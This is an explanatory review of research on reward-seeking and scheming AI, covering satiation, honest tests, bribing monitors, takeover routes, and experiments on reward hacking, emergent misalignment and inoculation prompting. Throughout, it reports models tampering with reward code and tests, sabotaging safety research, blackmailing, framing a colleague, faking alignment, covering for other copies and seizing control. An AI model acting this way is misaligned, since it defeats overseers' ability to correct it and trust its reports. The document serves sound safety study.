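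### Why a reward-seeker may be safer than a schemer

Alex Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) argues that fitness-seeking models are less ambitious, more selfish and easier to notice than schemers.

Reward-seekers are easier to satisfy because they lack ambition. Suppose a model without scruples gets a score of 0.95 by cooperating, 1 if it seizes control of the grader, and 0 if it tries and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 95%. If cooperating earned it 0.5, it should try whenever that chance is above 50%. Developers could therefore gain some safety by giving a released model high scores as long as it appears to cooperate, which Mallen calls satiation. This can't be done for a schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible, because anything people would willingly give it is tiny compared with what it could make after a takeover.

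A reward-seeker may also have too little time to benefit from a takeover. Carlsmith considers a case in which no AI could take over for at least six months. A model that cares only about reward on a shorter episode would then have no reason to help prepare a takeover, and would report other AIs' preparations if reporting earned it more reward. But Redwood Research notes that many conversations might share a reward for their combined work, and a model that thinks of its whole deployment as one episode has time for a much more ambitious plan.

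This short horizon also makes a reward-seeker more useful. Carlsmith imagines asking a model to hack a computer so that a blue banana appears on the screen. People can check the result even if they couldn't produce it themselves, so a reward-seeker does its best. A schemer might fail on purpose to hide what it can do. When people can't check the work, both may do it badly. Carlsmith compares the reward-seeker's research to buggy software that impresses a boss who can't program, and the schemer's to software that secretly embezzles the company's money.

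It would be unwise to rely on selfishness to stop copies of a reward-seeker from conspiring. Selfishness should make conspiracy harder, since one copy gains nothing from another's reward. But copies that gained control of the reward system could reward the ones that had helped them while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight inclination to return favours might be enough for them to cooperate. There is also some evidence that separate copies may not look after only themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate runs had helped one another try to cheat on a test, and that some had risked failing their own tasks to do so. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this, and nobody has established that they were reward-seekers.

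Finally, people will probably notice a reward-seeker. It has no reason to wait for a better opportunity, because the current episode is the only one it cares about, and it may not mind being caught later. Developers would see it cheat in new ways, sometimes brazenly. Mallen doubts that this would be enough to make them stop. The cheating might get worse so gradually that they get used to it, and they might release the model anyway because it is useful.

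### Honest tests

Developers can also look for the motive with an honest test, in which they offer a model high reward for openly bad behaviour and tell it the truth about the offer. Carlsmith, who takes the idea from Holden Karnofsky, gives two examples. Developers could let the model control everything that determines its reward and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. Or they could give it credible evidence that a dishonest or harmful answer will score well. A capable model might detect a trap, in which developers deceive it about its situation, but an honest test is supposed to work even when the model knows exactly what is going on.

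The offer should work well on a reward-seeker, because the developers are offering reward, the only thing it wants. With a schemer, they have to guess what it wants. They could let it use a secure computing cluster however it likes, but it may want something the cluster can't provide, or expect to get much more later by continuing to pretend to be aligned.

The main difficulty is getting the model to believe the offer. It might suspect that developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train it not to do so again, especially if they have lied to it before. Developers also have to offer something the model wants. If a model cares about which of its actions training strengthens, it gains nothing from a high score on behaviour that developers then train against.

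The results are also hard to use. Discarding the models that accept the offer can leave ones that hide their motives better, and training a model to refuse may only teach it to distrust the offer. Redwood Research concludes that a company in a race may have to choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training against the warning signs, and losing. A company that isn't racing could leave the results out of training and keep looking for a better method.

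### Reward on the episode, later reward and deployment

How much of this reassurance holds depends on exactly what the model wants. The argument so far assumes that it wants reward over the whole episode. But policy gradient methods strengthen each action according to the rewards that follow it, so a model might instead learn to choose each action for the sake of those later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, the two motives lead to the same behaviour.

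If developers score actions separately, a model that wants the highest total reward can act differently from one that cares about each action's return. Suppose a model first writes a plan, which an overseer rates, and then a program, which tests score. With an honest plan, the plan gets 0.8 and the program gets 0.6. A slightly odd plan gets only 0.7, but it lets the model cheat on the program and score 1. A model that wants the highest total chooses the odd plan, which gives 1.7 instead of 1.4. If training credits the plan only with the overseer's rating, a model that cares about each action's return chooses the honest plan. Such a model might be safer, since it could hardly take over the world with one action. A takeover would require its actions to work together, even though it chooses each one for its own return. Redwood Research isn't very reassured by how difficult that sounds.

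A model that wants to be deployed is more dangerous, partly because it would refuse an honest test in order to stay in use. As a monitor, it might also cover for another copy of itself, because developers who learned of the copy's misbehaviour might withdraw them all. Unlike a schemer, it cares about influence for as long as the deployment lasts, not for decades. Some of these models might settle for a modest job, such as reviewing code alongside other AIs, which developers could offer in return for honesty. But a model whose immediate wants are satisfied may give more weight to a weaker wish for lasting influence.

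Real motives will probably be mixed. Redwood Research distinguishes reward-seekers that always act as though they might be in training from those that act on other motives once they believe they aren't in training. In the second case, a little goodwill could make the model do better safety research than its training would suggest. A little long-term ambition could instead lead it to plant a weakness in its developers' code, which would barely reduce its reward.

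### Work that only looks good

Mallen describes four ways these motives could cause people to lose control of AI. He expects the earliest to be what he calls Potemkin work, in which a model that cares only about what someone might check produces research that looks thorough and plays down its problems. AI companies increasingly rely on AIs to develop new AIs, and some hope AIs will also do much of the safety research.

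He argues that this would hold back safety more than capabilities. Researchers can run an experiment to see whether a new training method improves performance, but they can't easily check a strategy for keeping a superintelligence under control. Sloppy AIs could therefore speed up AI development while giving people false confidence in their safety plans. Mallen notes that if people were going to do the safety work themselves, sloppy AIs might help by giving them more time. Carlsmith is less sure that safety research is so hard to check, because much of the important work on roughly human-level models might consist of fairly simple experiments.

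Potemkin work doesn't require reward pursuit. If raters prefer reports without awkward caveats, training can reinforce a habit of leaving them out. Mallen concedes that Potemkin work doesn't even require a bad habit. A model may do poor work in areas that are hard to check because training gave it no useful feedback there, or it may not try very hard. Potemkin work could therefore still cause harm if both the selection claim and the reward-pursuit claim are false.

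Reward pursuit changes how developers could fix the problem. A model that lacks the skill would need to learn it, whereas a reward-seeker only has to learn what earns reward and can then work out how to do it. A little training with a better grader might redirect it. Even a description of the new grader might be enough, if developers have been truthful about such things in the past.

Another possible fix is satiation. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog, an analogy it credits to Finnveden. A hungry dog works hard while the trainer is watching and has the food, but it is less helpful than a full dog when the trainer can't see it or there is food on the floor. An AI doing research that people can't check is in a similar position to the unwatched dog. Giving it a high score in advance might let it concentrate on the research,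 but only if it also has some wish to help.

### Motives that change after release

Mallen's second route is that a model's motives may change while it is in use. One copy could start to pursue an ambitious goal and spread it to others through shared memory, messages or code. This might need to happen only once. If each of a million copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of taking up such a goal, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Long-term goals also spread more easily, because a copy that wants only its current reward has no reason to recruit others. Mallen cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which often called itself MechaHitler on X for a while, as an example of an odd trait spreading in roughly this way.

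An ambitious goal could arise by chance, or because someone gave the copy a huge task. It could also develop during a cover-up, if each lie requires another and makes the consequences of discovery worse. None of this requires a desire for reward, and Mallen says the problem is definitely not unique to models that have one. A model with a habit of hiding its failures could get into the same kind of cover-up.

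Seeking reward does add one source of instability. A reward-seeker that becomes convinced nobody is training it has to decide what seeking reward now means. It might act on the small chance that it is still in training, fall back on its other motives, or reflect and adopt a new goal. A model that just has a habit of skipping tests doesn't face this question. Developers could avoid the problem by continuing to train the model while it is in use, but penalizing the misconduct they notice could teach the model to hide other misconduct.

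### Promises from other people and other AIs

Satisfying a reward-seeker takes so little that others can do it too. An intruder, or another AI planning a takeover, could promise a monitoring copy a high reward for keeping quiet. The promise is fairly believable if the takeover looks likely to succeed, since the winner would give up almost nothing by keeping it. By the earlier arithmetic, a monitor that gets 0.95 for honest work should accept a promise of 1 only if it is at least 95% sure of receiving it. A monitor that gets 0.5 is much easier to bribe, because it needs to be only 50% sure.

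Mallen also considers, more tentatively, incentives from people or AIs that never contact the model. Whoever is in power years from now might reward past actions that helped them. A model that cares about such rewards could start working for the side it expects to win, while a reward-seeker that cares only about what its developers give it in the current episode would ignore those future rewards.

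This route does need a model that pursues reward, or at least wants something else that an outsider can promise to provide. People can manipulate a model that has only habits, for example with a prompt that triggers the wrong one. But they have to find that prompt, and promising a future reward has no special influence on the model. A reward-seeker can work out for itself why it should accept such an offer.

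### Seizing control to secure the outcome

Mallen calls his fourth route outcome enforcement, and it is close to the branch of Cotra's argument in which Alex wants reward. Cooperation may give a model nearly everything it wants, but people are unpredictable and might change the grader or replace the model. If cooperating gets the model 95% of what it wants, and seizing control has a 99% chance of getting it everything, then seizing control serves its goals better. Satiation means a takeover needs a higher chance of success to be worth attempting, but a sufficiently capable model could still reach that chance.

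The model would also need enough time in the episode or enough help from other copies, and only weak scruples about taking control. Developers would also have to have failed to remove the motive after seeing its effects. Mallen thinks a reward-seeker that could easily take over would be at high risk of doing so. He somewhat doubts that models this capable would still be reward-seekers, because by then reflection or competition might have given them more ambitious goals, or AIs might be designing their successors' motives directly.

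Reward-seeking adds most to the risk argument by giving a model a reason to want control. A model that fakes test results only out of habit would not seize a data centre so that it could keep faking them.

### Whether anyone can tell a reward-seeker from a schemer

Much of the reassurance above depends on the model wanting reward for its own sake. Satiation and short episodes offer little protection if the model wants reward as a means to power. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers who studied the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, says some people found its pursuit of reward less concerning because they thought it was a simple reward-seeker. He thinks the right interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

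He made this argument in the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which describes a version of o3 from late in training that often followed hints about its reward against direct instructions. Another commenter thought this resembled an honest test, and that a schemer would have been foolish to give itself away. Schoen replied that following the hints might not have given a schemer away, because developers are unlikely to carry out expensive retraining over cheating in a toy environment. A schemer could therefore reasonably take the reward. The model's written reasoning didn't settle the question, because it repeatedly changed direction about the test's purpose and supported almost any interpretation.

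Accepting the offer is strong evidence of reward-seeking only if a schemer would be much less likely to accept. Suppose that a reward-seeker and a schemer seem equally likely before the test, and that a reward-seeker accepts 90% of the time. If a schemer accepts 10% of the time, a model that accepts is nine times as likely to be a reward-seeker as a schemer. If a schemer thinks that cheating is harmless to its plans and accepts 80% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1. An honest test therefore has to make accepting harmful to a schemer's plans, for example by credibly telling the model that it will be retrained or withdrawn if it accepts.

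Schoen doesn't think this version of o3 was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable of long projects. He worries that people will draw the same comforting conclusion about later models that can carry out long projects. He adds that a schemer whose everyday reasoning no longer included its long-term goal would also look like a simple reward-seeker.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says instead that current models probably try to please graders without an ulterior motive, though it notes that all of Apollo's results fit either explanation. It suggests a better test, which is to change whether a model believes its graders have power over its long-term goals. If the model tries less hard to please graders it believes lack that power, it was probably pleasing them as a means to those goals. Until someone runs that test successfully, Schoen's caution seems justified.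 Today's models may well be simple reward-seekers, but that is a poor basis for deciding how much to trust more capable ones.

The table sets out what each route to harm has to assume, including the routes that do not depend on reward.

| Route to harm | Must graders err? | Must the model pursue reward? | What else must be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits of cheating | Yes | No | The model tries the cheat often enough in training |
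| Work that only looks good | No, missing feedback is enough | No | People rely on work that they can't check |
| Motives that change after release | No | No, but it adds a source of instability | A copy adopts an ambitious goal and can spread it |
| Manipulation by promises | Not directly, but errors favour the motive | Yes, or want something else that outsiders can offer | The model believes the promise and has the access to help |
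| Seizing control to secure reward or deployment | Not directly, but errors favour the motive | Yes, or want to be deployed | Takeover is more reliable than cooperation, the model has enough time or help, and its scruples are weak |
| Scheming | No | Only as a means | The model has a long-term goal and expects good performance to bring it power |
| Takeover by a model that never aimed at reward | No | No | The model has a goal that outlasts its tasks, a real chance of success and no firm objection to taking control |

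## Training experiments: what exploiting a flawed grader teaches a model

If a model that exploits a flawed grader learns only a habit, it should cheat in the same ways on similar tasks and otherwise behave normally. Researchers have tested this by training models on tasks that reward cheating, then watching how they behave in largely unrelated situations.

Their behaviour there is a clue to what they learned. A reward-seeker would also try new tricks, but it has no obvious reason to praise a dictator in casual conversation. A model that has come to see itself as a malicious assistant might, because that is how such an assistant would talk.

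### From flattery to editing the reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Turner cites in support of his prediction, was an early test of whether small exploits lead to larger ones. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits. At first it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and later by editing a checklist to say it had finished work it hadn't done. The researchers then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to change.

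The model changed the code that decided its score in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A comparison model that had not gone through the series of training tasks never changed the code in 100,000 attempts. So training on the exploits did lead to worse behavior, but very rarely, and after a series of tasks that the researchers had designed to lead there. The result is also weak evidence about the model's motive. The model had already learned to edit one file that decided its score, and the last task offered it another, so a fairly broad habit of editing such files would explain the result about as well as a wish for reward.

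### Misconduct that nobody rewarded

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct produces many other kinds, is called emergent misalignment. Betley's team used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so there was no grader to exploit.

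In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to exploits. They collected over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the evaluation of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and fine-tuned several models on them. The models then gamed new tasks and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also fantasised about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. One would expect a reward-seeker to prefer ignorant graders, but not to encourage poisoning, since none of the exploits it was trained on involved anything similar.

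Fine-tuning on examples may be a poor guide to reinforcement learning, though. GPT-4.1 was imitating exploits that someone else had written, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that the model already shows at least occasionally. An appendix to OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports more mixed results from both kinds of training. It covers a version of o3-mini that had learned to exploit its graders in reinforcement learning and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on records of such exploits. Both scored 0% on the main test for emergent misalignment. But the o3-mini model sabotaged oversight more often than a version that didn't cheat, and GPT-4o showed more activity in a "toxic persona" feature, an internal pattern that the researchers had linked to emergent misalignment in other models. GPT-4o seems to have moved some way towards a bad character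 without showing it in its answers.

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used a setup closer to how companies train the models they release. They taught a model about a few exploits, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it beforehand on invented articles and blog posts about them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where those exploits worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

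Nobody had rewarded any of this. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the misconduct remained on some tests where it worked as an agent. The experiment is the strongest evidence that learning to fool a grader can damage a model's conduct in general. However, the researchers had made the exploits unusually easy to find, and outsiders cannot inspect the model or the tasks.

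### Repeating the experiment with open models

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with models that anyone can download. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss on programming-contest problems whose tests a model could fool in three ways, such as by ending the program before the tests ran. In one version, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them anyway. In the other, the models instead read roughly 70,000 invented documents about the exploits, and only the two Olmo models then learned to cheat.

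Misconduct beyond the cheating itself varied by test and by training run. In one test, the model acts as a trading assistant whose role will expand if a human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. In one run, the smaller Olmo model framed the colleague 65% of the time but gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions only 2.5% of the time. In a second run of the same training, it framed the colleague 39% of the time. When the prompt described the exploits, gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat but hardly changed otherwise. Some of the misconduct may not have come from cheating. Reading the documents made two of the models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, and one comparison model drifted towards misalignment even though the exploits had been disabled.

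In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and the prompt hinted at how. They repeated each version of the training four or five times. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on a set of conduct tests, which covered framing a colleague and blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Its conduct did not worsen in this way in runs where it never learned to cheat. This is good evidence that the cheating caused the worse behavior, at least for one model on one set of tasks.

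Another experiment in 2026 had the opposite result. Researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning alone, on a more varied set of programming tasks, without telling them that exploits existed. Both models found some and learned to cheat reliably. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and eventually learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also tried to cheat more often on unfamiliar tasks. But their misalignment scores on Anthropic's tests were close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before the training.

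The researchers then tried to produce emergent misalignment on purpose. They took a model that had already learned to cheat and kept rewarding it for cheating, while telling it that cheating was profoundly unsafe and that it must never do it. The model obeyed briefly, then went back to cheating, but its behavior elsewhere still didn't get worse.

### Why the results disagree

The choice of models may be part of the explanation, since Golechha and colleagues also saw little change in gpt-oss-120b. Companies had already given Kimi and gpt-oss-120b a lot of safety training, which might have taught them to keep cheating on a test separate from wishing people harm. But the choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because both became broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on examples of misconduct. There may also be some publication bias, since one researcher reported that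 several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning had failed and were never published.

The variety of exploits may matter too. A model might come to think of itself as the sort of assistant that cheats if the same three tricks work on every task, but just learn a set of tricks if it needs dozens. This is a little surprising, because in the race between dispositions described earlier, variety favoured the general disposition to find out what the grader checks. gpt-oss-120b and Kimi seem to have learned only a weak form of that disposition. In one maze task, they could have searched the computer for the file that computed the score, but they usually didn't look. The few times they found it, they exploited it. Almost all of their training tasks were in software engineering, though, so there may have been fewer kinds of grader error than the number of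 tricks suggests.

It may also matter whether anyone tells the model what it is doing. MacDiarmid, Golechha, Jose and their colleagues all described the exploits to their models, in documents or in the prompt. A model that has just read about "reward hacking" may connect its own behaviour with everything else it has read about AIs that cheat, much of it alarming, while a model that stumbles on a trick may never do so. The experiment with stern warnings counts somewhat against this, because the warnings described exactly what kind of behaviour the model was engaged in. But the warnings came only after the model had learned to cheat, and it never mentioned them in its reasoning.

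No one has tested any of these explanations by changing one thing at a time across the experiments. The last is the easiest to test, since researchers can keep the exploit and the reward the same and change only how the prompt describes them.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting can be used in reinforcement learning, for example with the coding model whose test checks invoices for the wrong order.

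1. The developers add a sentence to the training prompt saying that only passing the tests matters here.
2. The model writes a program that satisfies the faulty test.
3. The grader gives it the same reward as before.
4. The update makes that kind of program more probable after a prompt containing the sentence.
5. The developers remove the sentence before releasing the model.

In the policy gradient formula, the return $G_t$ stays the same. Only the situation $s_t$ changes, because the prompt is part of it.

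Jose and Stastny tried inoculation on Llama, with a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to cheat, but it did about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it in training Claude.

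The selection claim correctly predicts that the model will cheat with or without the extra sentence. It doesn't predict that one model will go on to blackmail people and the other won't, because the grader makes the same errors and gives the same rewards in both cases.

A wish for reward may still play a part. A model that has been told to pass the tests can do so out of obedience, so the sentence might prevent a wish for reward from forming as well as a bad self-image. The other models' behavior is better evidence against such a wish, because no grader had rewarded them for blackmail or for framing a colleague. This isn't conclusive, since both acts protect or expand the AI's role, which might appeal to a model that wants to be deployed. GPT-4.1's advice about husbands is much harder to explain this way.

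Two teams had separately developed the technique for supervised fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often in capitals.

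They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data: Betley's insecure code, the exploits from *School of Reward Hacks*, and examples of odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets caused some emergent misalignment without the instruction, and much less with it. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, gamed evaluations or professed odd tastes when the instruction was removed. Training can therefore teach a narrow habit while teaching much less of the generally bad character that the same examples would otherwise produce. The results for odd tastes also show that emergent misalignment doesn't require a grader's error, or any misconduct in the training data.

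In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the technique to reduce cheating on programming tests. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on solutions that worked only for the one test in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for code of that kind, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than it did after the same training without the request. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training example was a cheat, presumably because it had learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

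The paper with the Spanish example suggests that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising, which leaves training less to change. Suppose a model would cheat 2% of the time after an ordinary prompt, but 90% after one that asks it to cheat. To make cheating 99% likely, training has to raise its log-odds by about 8.5 in the first case and only about 2.4 in the second. If a fixed share of that increase carries over to other prompts, the inoculated model's tendency to cheat on them rises much less.

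This fits most of the evidence. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction that depends on an invented fact works only if the model has already learned that fact. But the instructions protected Qwen 2 even though none of them got it to cheat before training. Perhaps they made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear, or perhaps the model learned during training what the instructions meant. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

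### Changing what the model associates with cheating

If the damage depends on how a model interprets cheating, developers might be able to change that interpretation in advance. Jose and Stastny tried this too. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a respectable way to help developers find weaknesses. The model seemed to adopt this view. It described reward hacking favorably, defended it in debates, and approved of its own cheating when shown it.

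The model nevertheless became more misaligned than one that had never read the documents. Combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without them. The documents had raised the scores somewhat before reinforcement learning, but cheating raised them much further. Adding the usual inoculating sentence to the prompt still reduced misalignment.

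In a second test, they wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat had not previously affected Llama's ethical reasoning, but after training on these documents, it made Llama give noticeably more answers based on consequences.

This is some of the best evidence about how misconduct spreads. Nobody rewarded the model for its opinions on ethics, and a wish for reward would not have changed them. The researchers created an arbitrary link between cheating and a way of thinking, and training the model to cheat brought out that way of thinking. The same mechanism would explain emergent misalignment if pretraining has already linked cheating with malice. Jose and Stastny suspect that their documents could create a new link but were too weak to break this old one, since pretraining involves thousands of times more text.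 The documents may even have reinforced the old link by making the model think about reward hacking more.

It also makes it less clear that a model with a mistaken belief is easier to correct than one with a bad motive. If asked, Llama would have described reward hacking as fine and helpful, but cheating still affected the rest of its behaviour despite that belief.

### When the misconduct comes back

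Inoculation may hide misconduct without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first tested a simpler precaution, diluting bad training examples with good ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

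Inoculated models also have triggers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with other instructions. It gave misaligned answers after "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model and one fine-tuned to write secure code did not. The model had apparently learned to behave badly after a short description of what kind of assistant it was, even a flattering one.

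In the oddest case, training data made GPT-4.1 identify as Hitler when a question specified a certain answer format. Without inoculation, it did so 31% of the time. When the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was used during training, the model almost never did so afterward unless the researchers put the instruction back, and then it did so nearly every time. Adding "Never adopt any unexpected characters" after training often had the same effect, although it means the opposite. A differently worded inoculation left the model with far fewer triggers, so the danger depends heavily on details that developers may not think to check.

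*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour if it puts the network in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced. The similarity of these states predicts a prompt's effect better than the similarity of the wording does, which may be why an instruction with the opposite meaning can still trigger the behaviour.

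These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning might cause less misalignment, because the model trains on its own answers and usually on its own written reasoning. To imitate training on its own answers, Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers or another model's. When they repeated the training instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of that reduction remained when the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the empty space for it, and nobody has explained why.

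Nobody has yet looked thoroughly for such triggers in models inoculated during reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation with the smaller Olmo model, and the inoculated versions behaved worst on two of their tests. This is weak evidence against the technique, because they tried only one model, in training that produced little misalignment to begin with. Inoculation also requires developers to know which behaviour to describe, and two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave on request.

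Triggers also make it harder to say what a model's self-concept is. GPT-4.1 learned to be different characters after different prompts, rather than a single good or bad one, and the bad character was still broadly bad when it appeared. If a coding assistant learned to cheat in training, programmers' everyday requests are the prompts most likely to bring the bad character back.

### Exploits learned from correct answers

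Inoculation uses the same prompt when the model writes an answer and when the update is computed. Recontextualization, which Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues proposed in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), uses two different prompts. The model first answers a prompt that discourages cheating. The developers then replace that prompt with one that permits cheating, and train the model as though it had answered the second prompt. An honest answer teaches the model to be honest even when it has permission to cheat. If the model cheated despite the first prompt, it learns less disobedience, because it is trained as though cheating had been allowed.

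In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and Gillioz found that swapping the prompts in the other direction does harm, as expected, even when every training answer is honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests by any means or get no reward. The model cheated 28% of the time. They discarded the answers in which it cheated, checked the rest partly by hand, and kept 146 honest ones. They then removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on those answers.

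The model cheated more on new problems of exactly the same kind. When the instruction stayed in place during training, the same sort of honest answers made it cheat less. The increase probably came from the reasoning before the answers. About a third of it included an intention to pass the tests, and a fifth noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a special case to satisfy the wrong test, then decided to write the correct program first. Training on this reasoning taught the model to consider cheating when nobody had suggested it, and sometimes it did cheat.

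The same answers also increased cheating in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. One reader suggests that those models had little to learn about considering an exploit and more to learn from examples that ended honestly. Still, every model cheated more than it did after ordinary training on honest answers. No one has yet trained a model on the answers without the reasoning as a control, so the programs themselves may have carried some trace of the deleted instruction. Azarbal and Gillioz don't think this mechanism explains why released models cheat.

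The experiment shows that a model can learn to cheat more even when the grader has almost no errors to exploit. The filter accepted only correct programs, but it also kept the reasoning that led to them. A developer who fixed every test could still end up with a model that cheats more, if training rewarded correct answers that the model reached by thinking about how to fool the tests.

Turner, who had suggested the experiment, counted it as a success for his view that training reinforces the thinking behind an action as well as the action. One commenter thought this conflated two claims. Training on written reasoning obviously makes a model more likely to write such reasoning, because the words are part of what it learns to produce. It is less certain that training strengthens the hidden computation that produced the words, because training can also create new computations, as Christiano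 had pointed out to Turner.

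## Measurements of whether models act on what they think the grader rewards

A model trying to help the user and a model trying to satisfy the grader often write the same program and earn the same reward. Even a model that cheats may do so out of habit or a mistaken belief rather than to satisfy the grader. To tell these motives apart, researchers need a test in which the user wants one thing and the grader rewards another, and they need to know what the model believes about both.

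In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model would have acted differently if it had believed something else about its grader. They point out that reading the model's reasoning isn't enough, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. When it does write about the grader, the text often doesn't lead clearly to what it does next.

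### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To change what a model believes, Højmark and colleagues fine-tune it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if a claim were true. Stating the claim in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may not believe it, or may suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show a model acting on this, because the fine-tuned model might then imitate what it had read.

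Their first version of the method, which used documents about only one party's wishes, failed when they tried it on a version of gpt-oss-120b they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about an invented EU law that required list comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and used list comprehensions for the leadership's sake. A model that only wants to help users might similarly learn that graders reward list comprehensions and infer that users like them too.

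The final version sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite, loops. $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the share of programs with list comprehensions when the model believes the grader wants them and the other party wants loops. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the other party has a negative gap.

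Percentage points can be misleading near 0% or 100%, where rates have little room to change. A 9-point rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, but a 9-point rise from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11. Most of the paper's comparisons therefore use log-odds, where multiplying the odds by a given factor always counts as the same size of change.

The researchers chose three features of Python style that don't affect whether a program is correct: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. Besides the grader, the parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law, which was a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half for each side.

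### Checking the method on known targets

A gap is informative only if it reflects what a model is aiming for. To test this, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target every time. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

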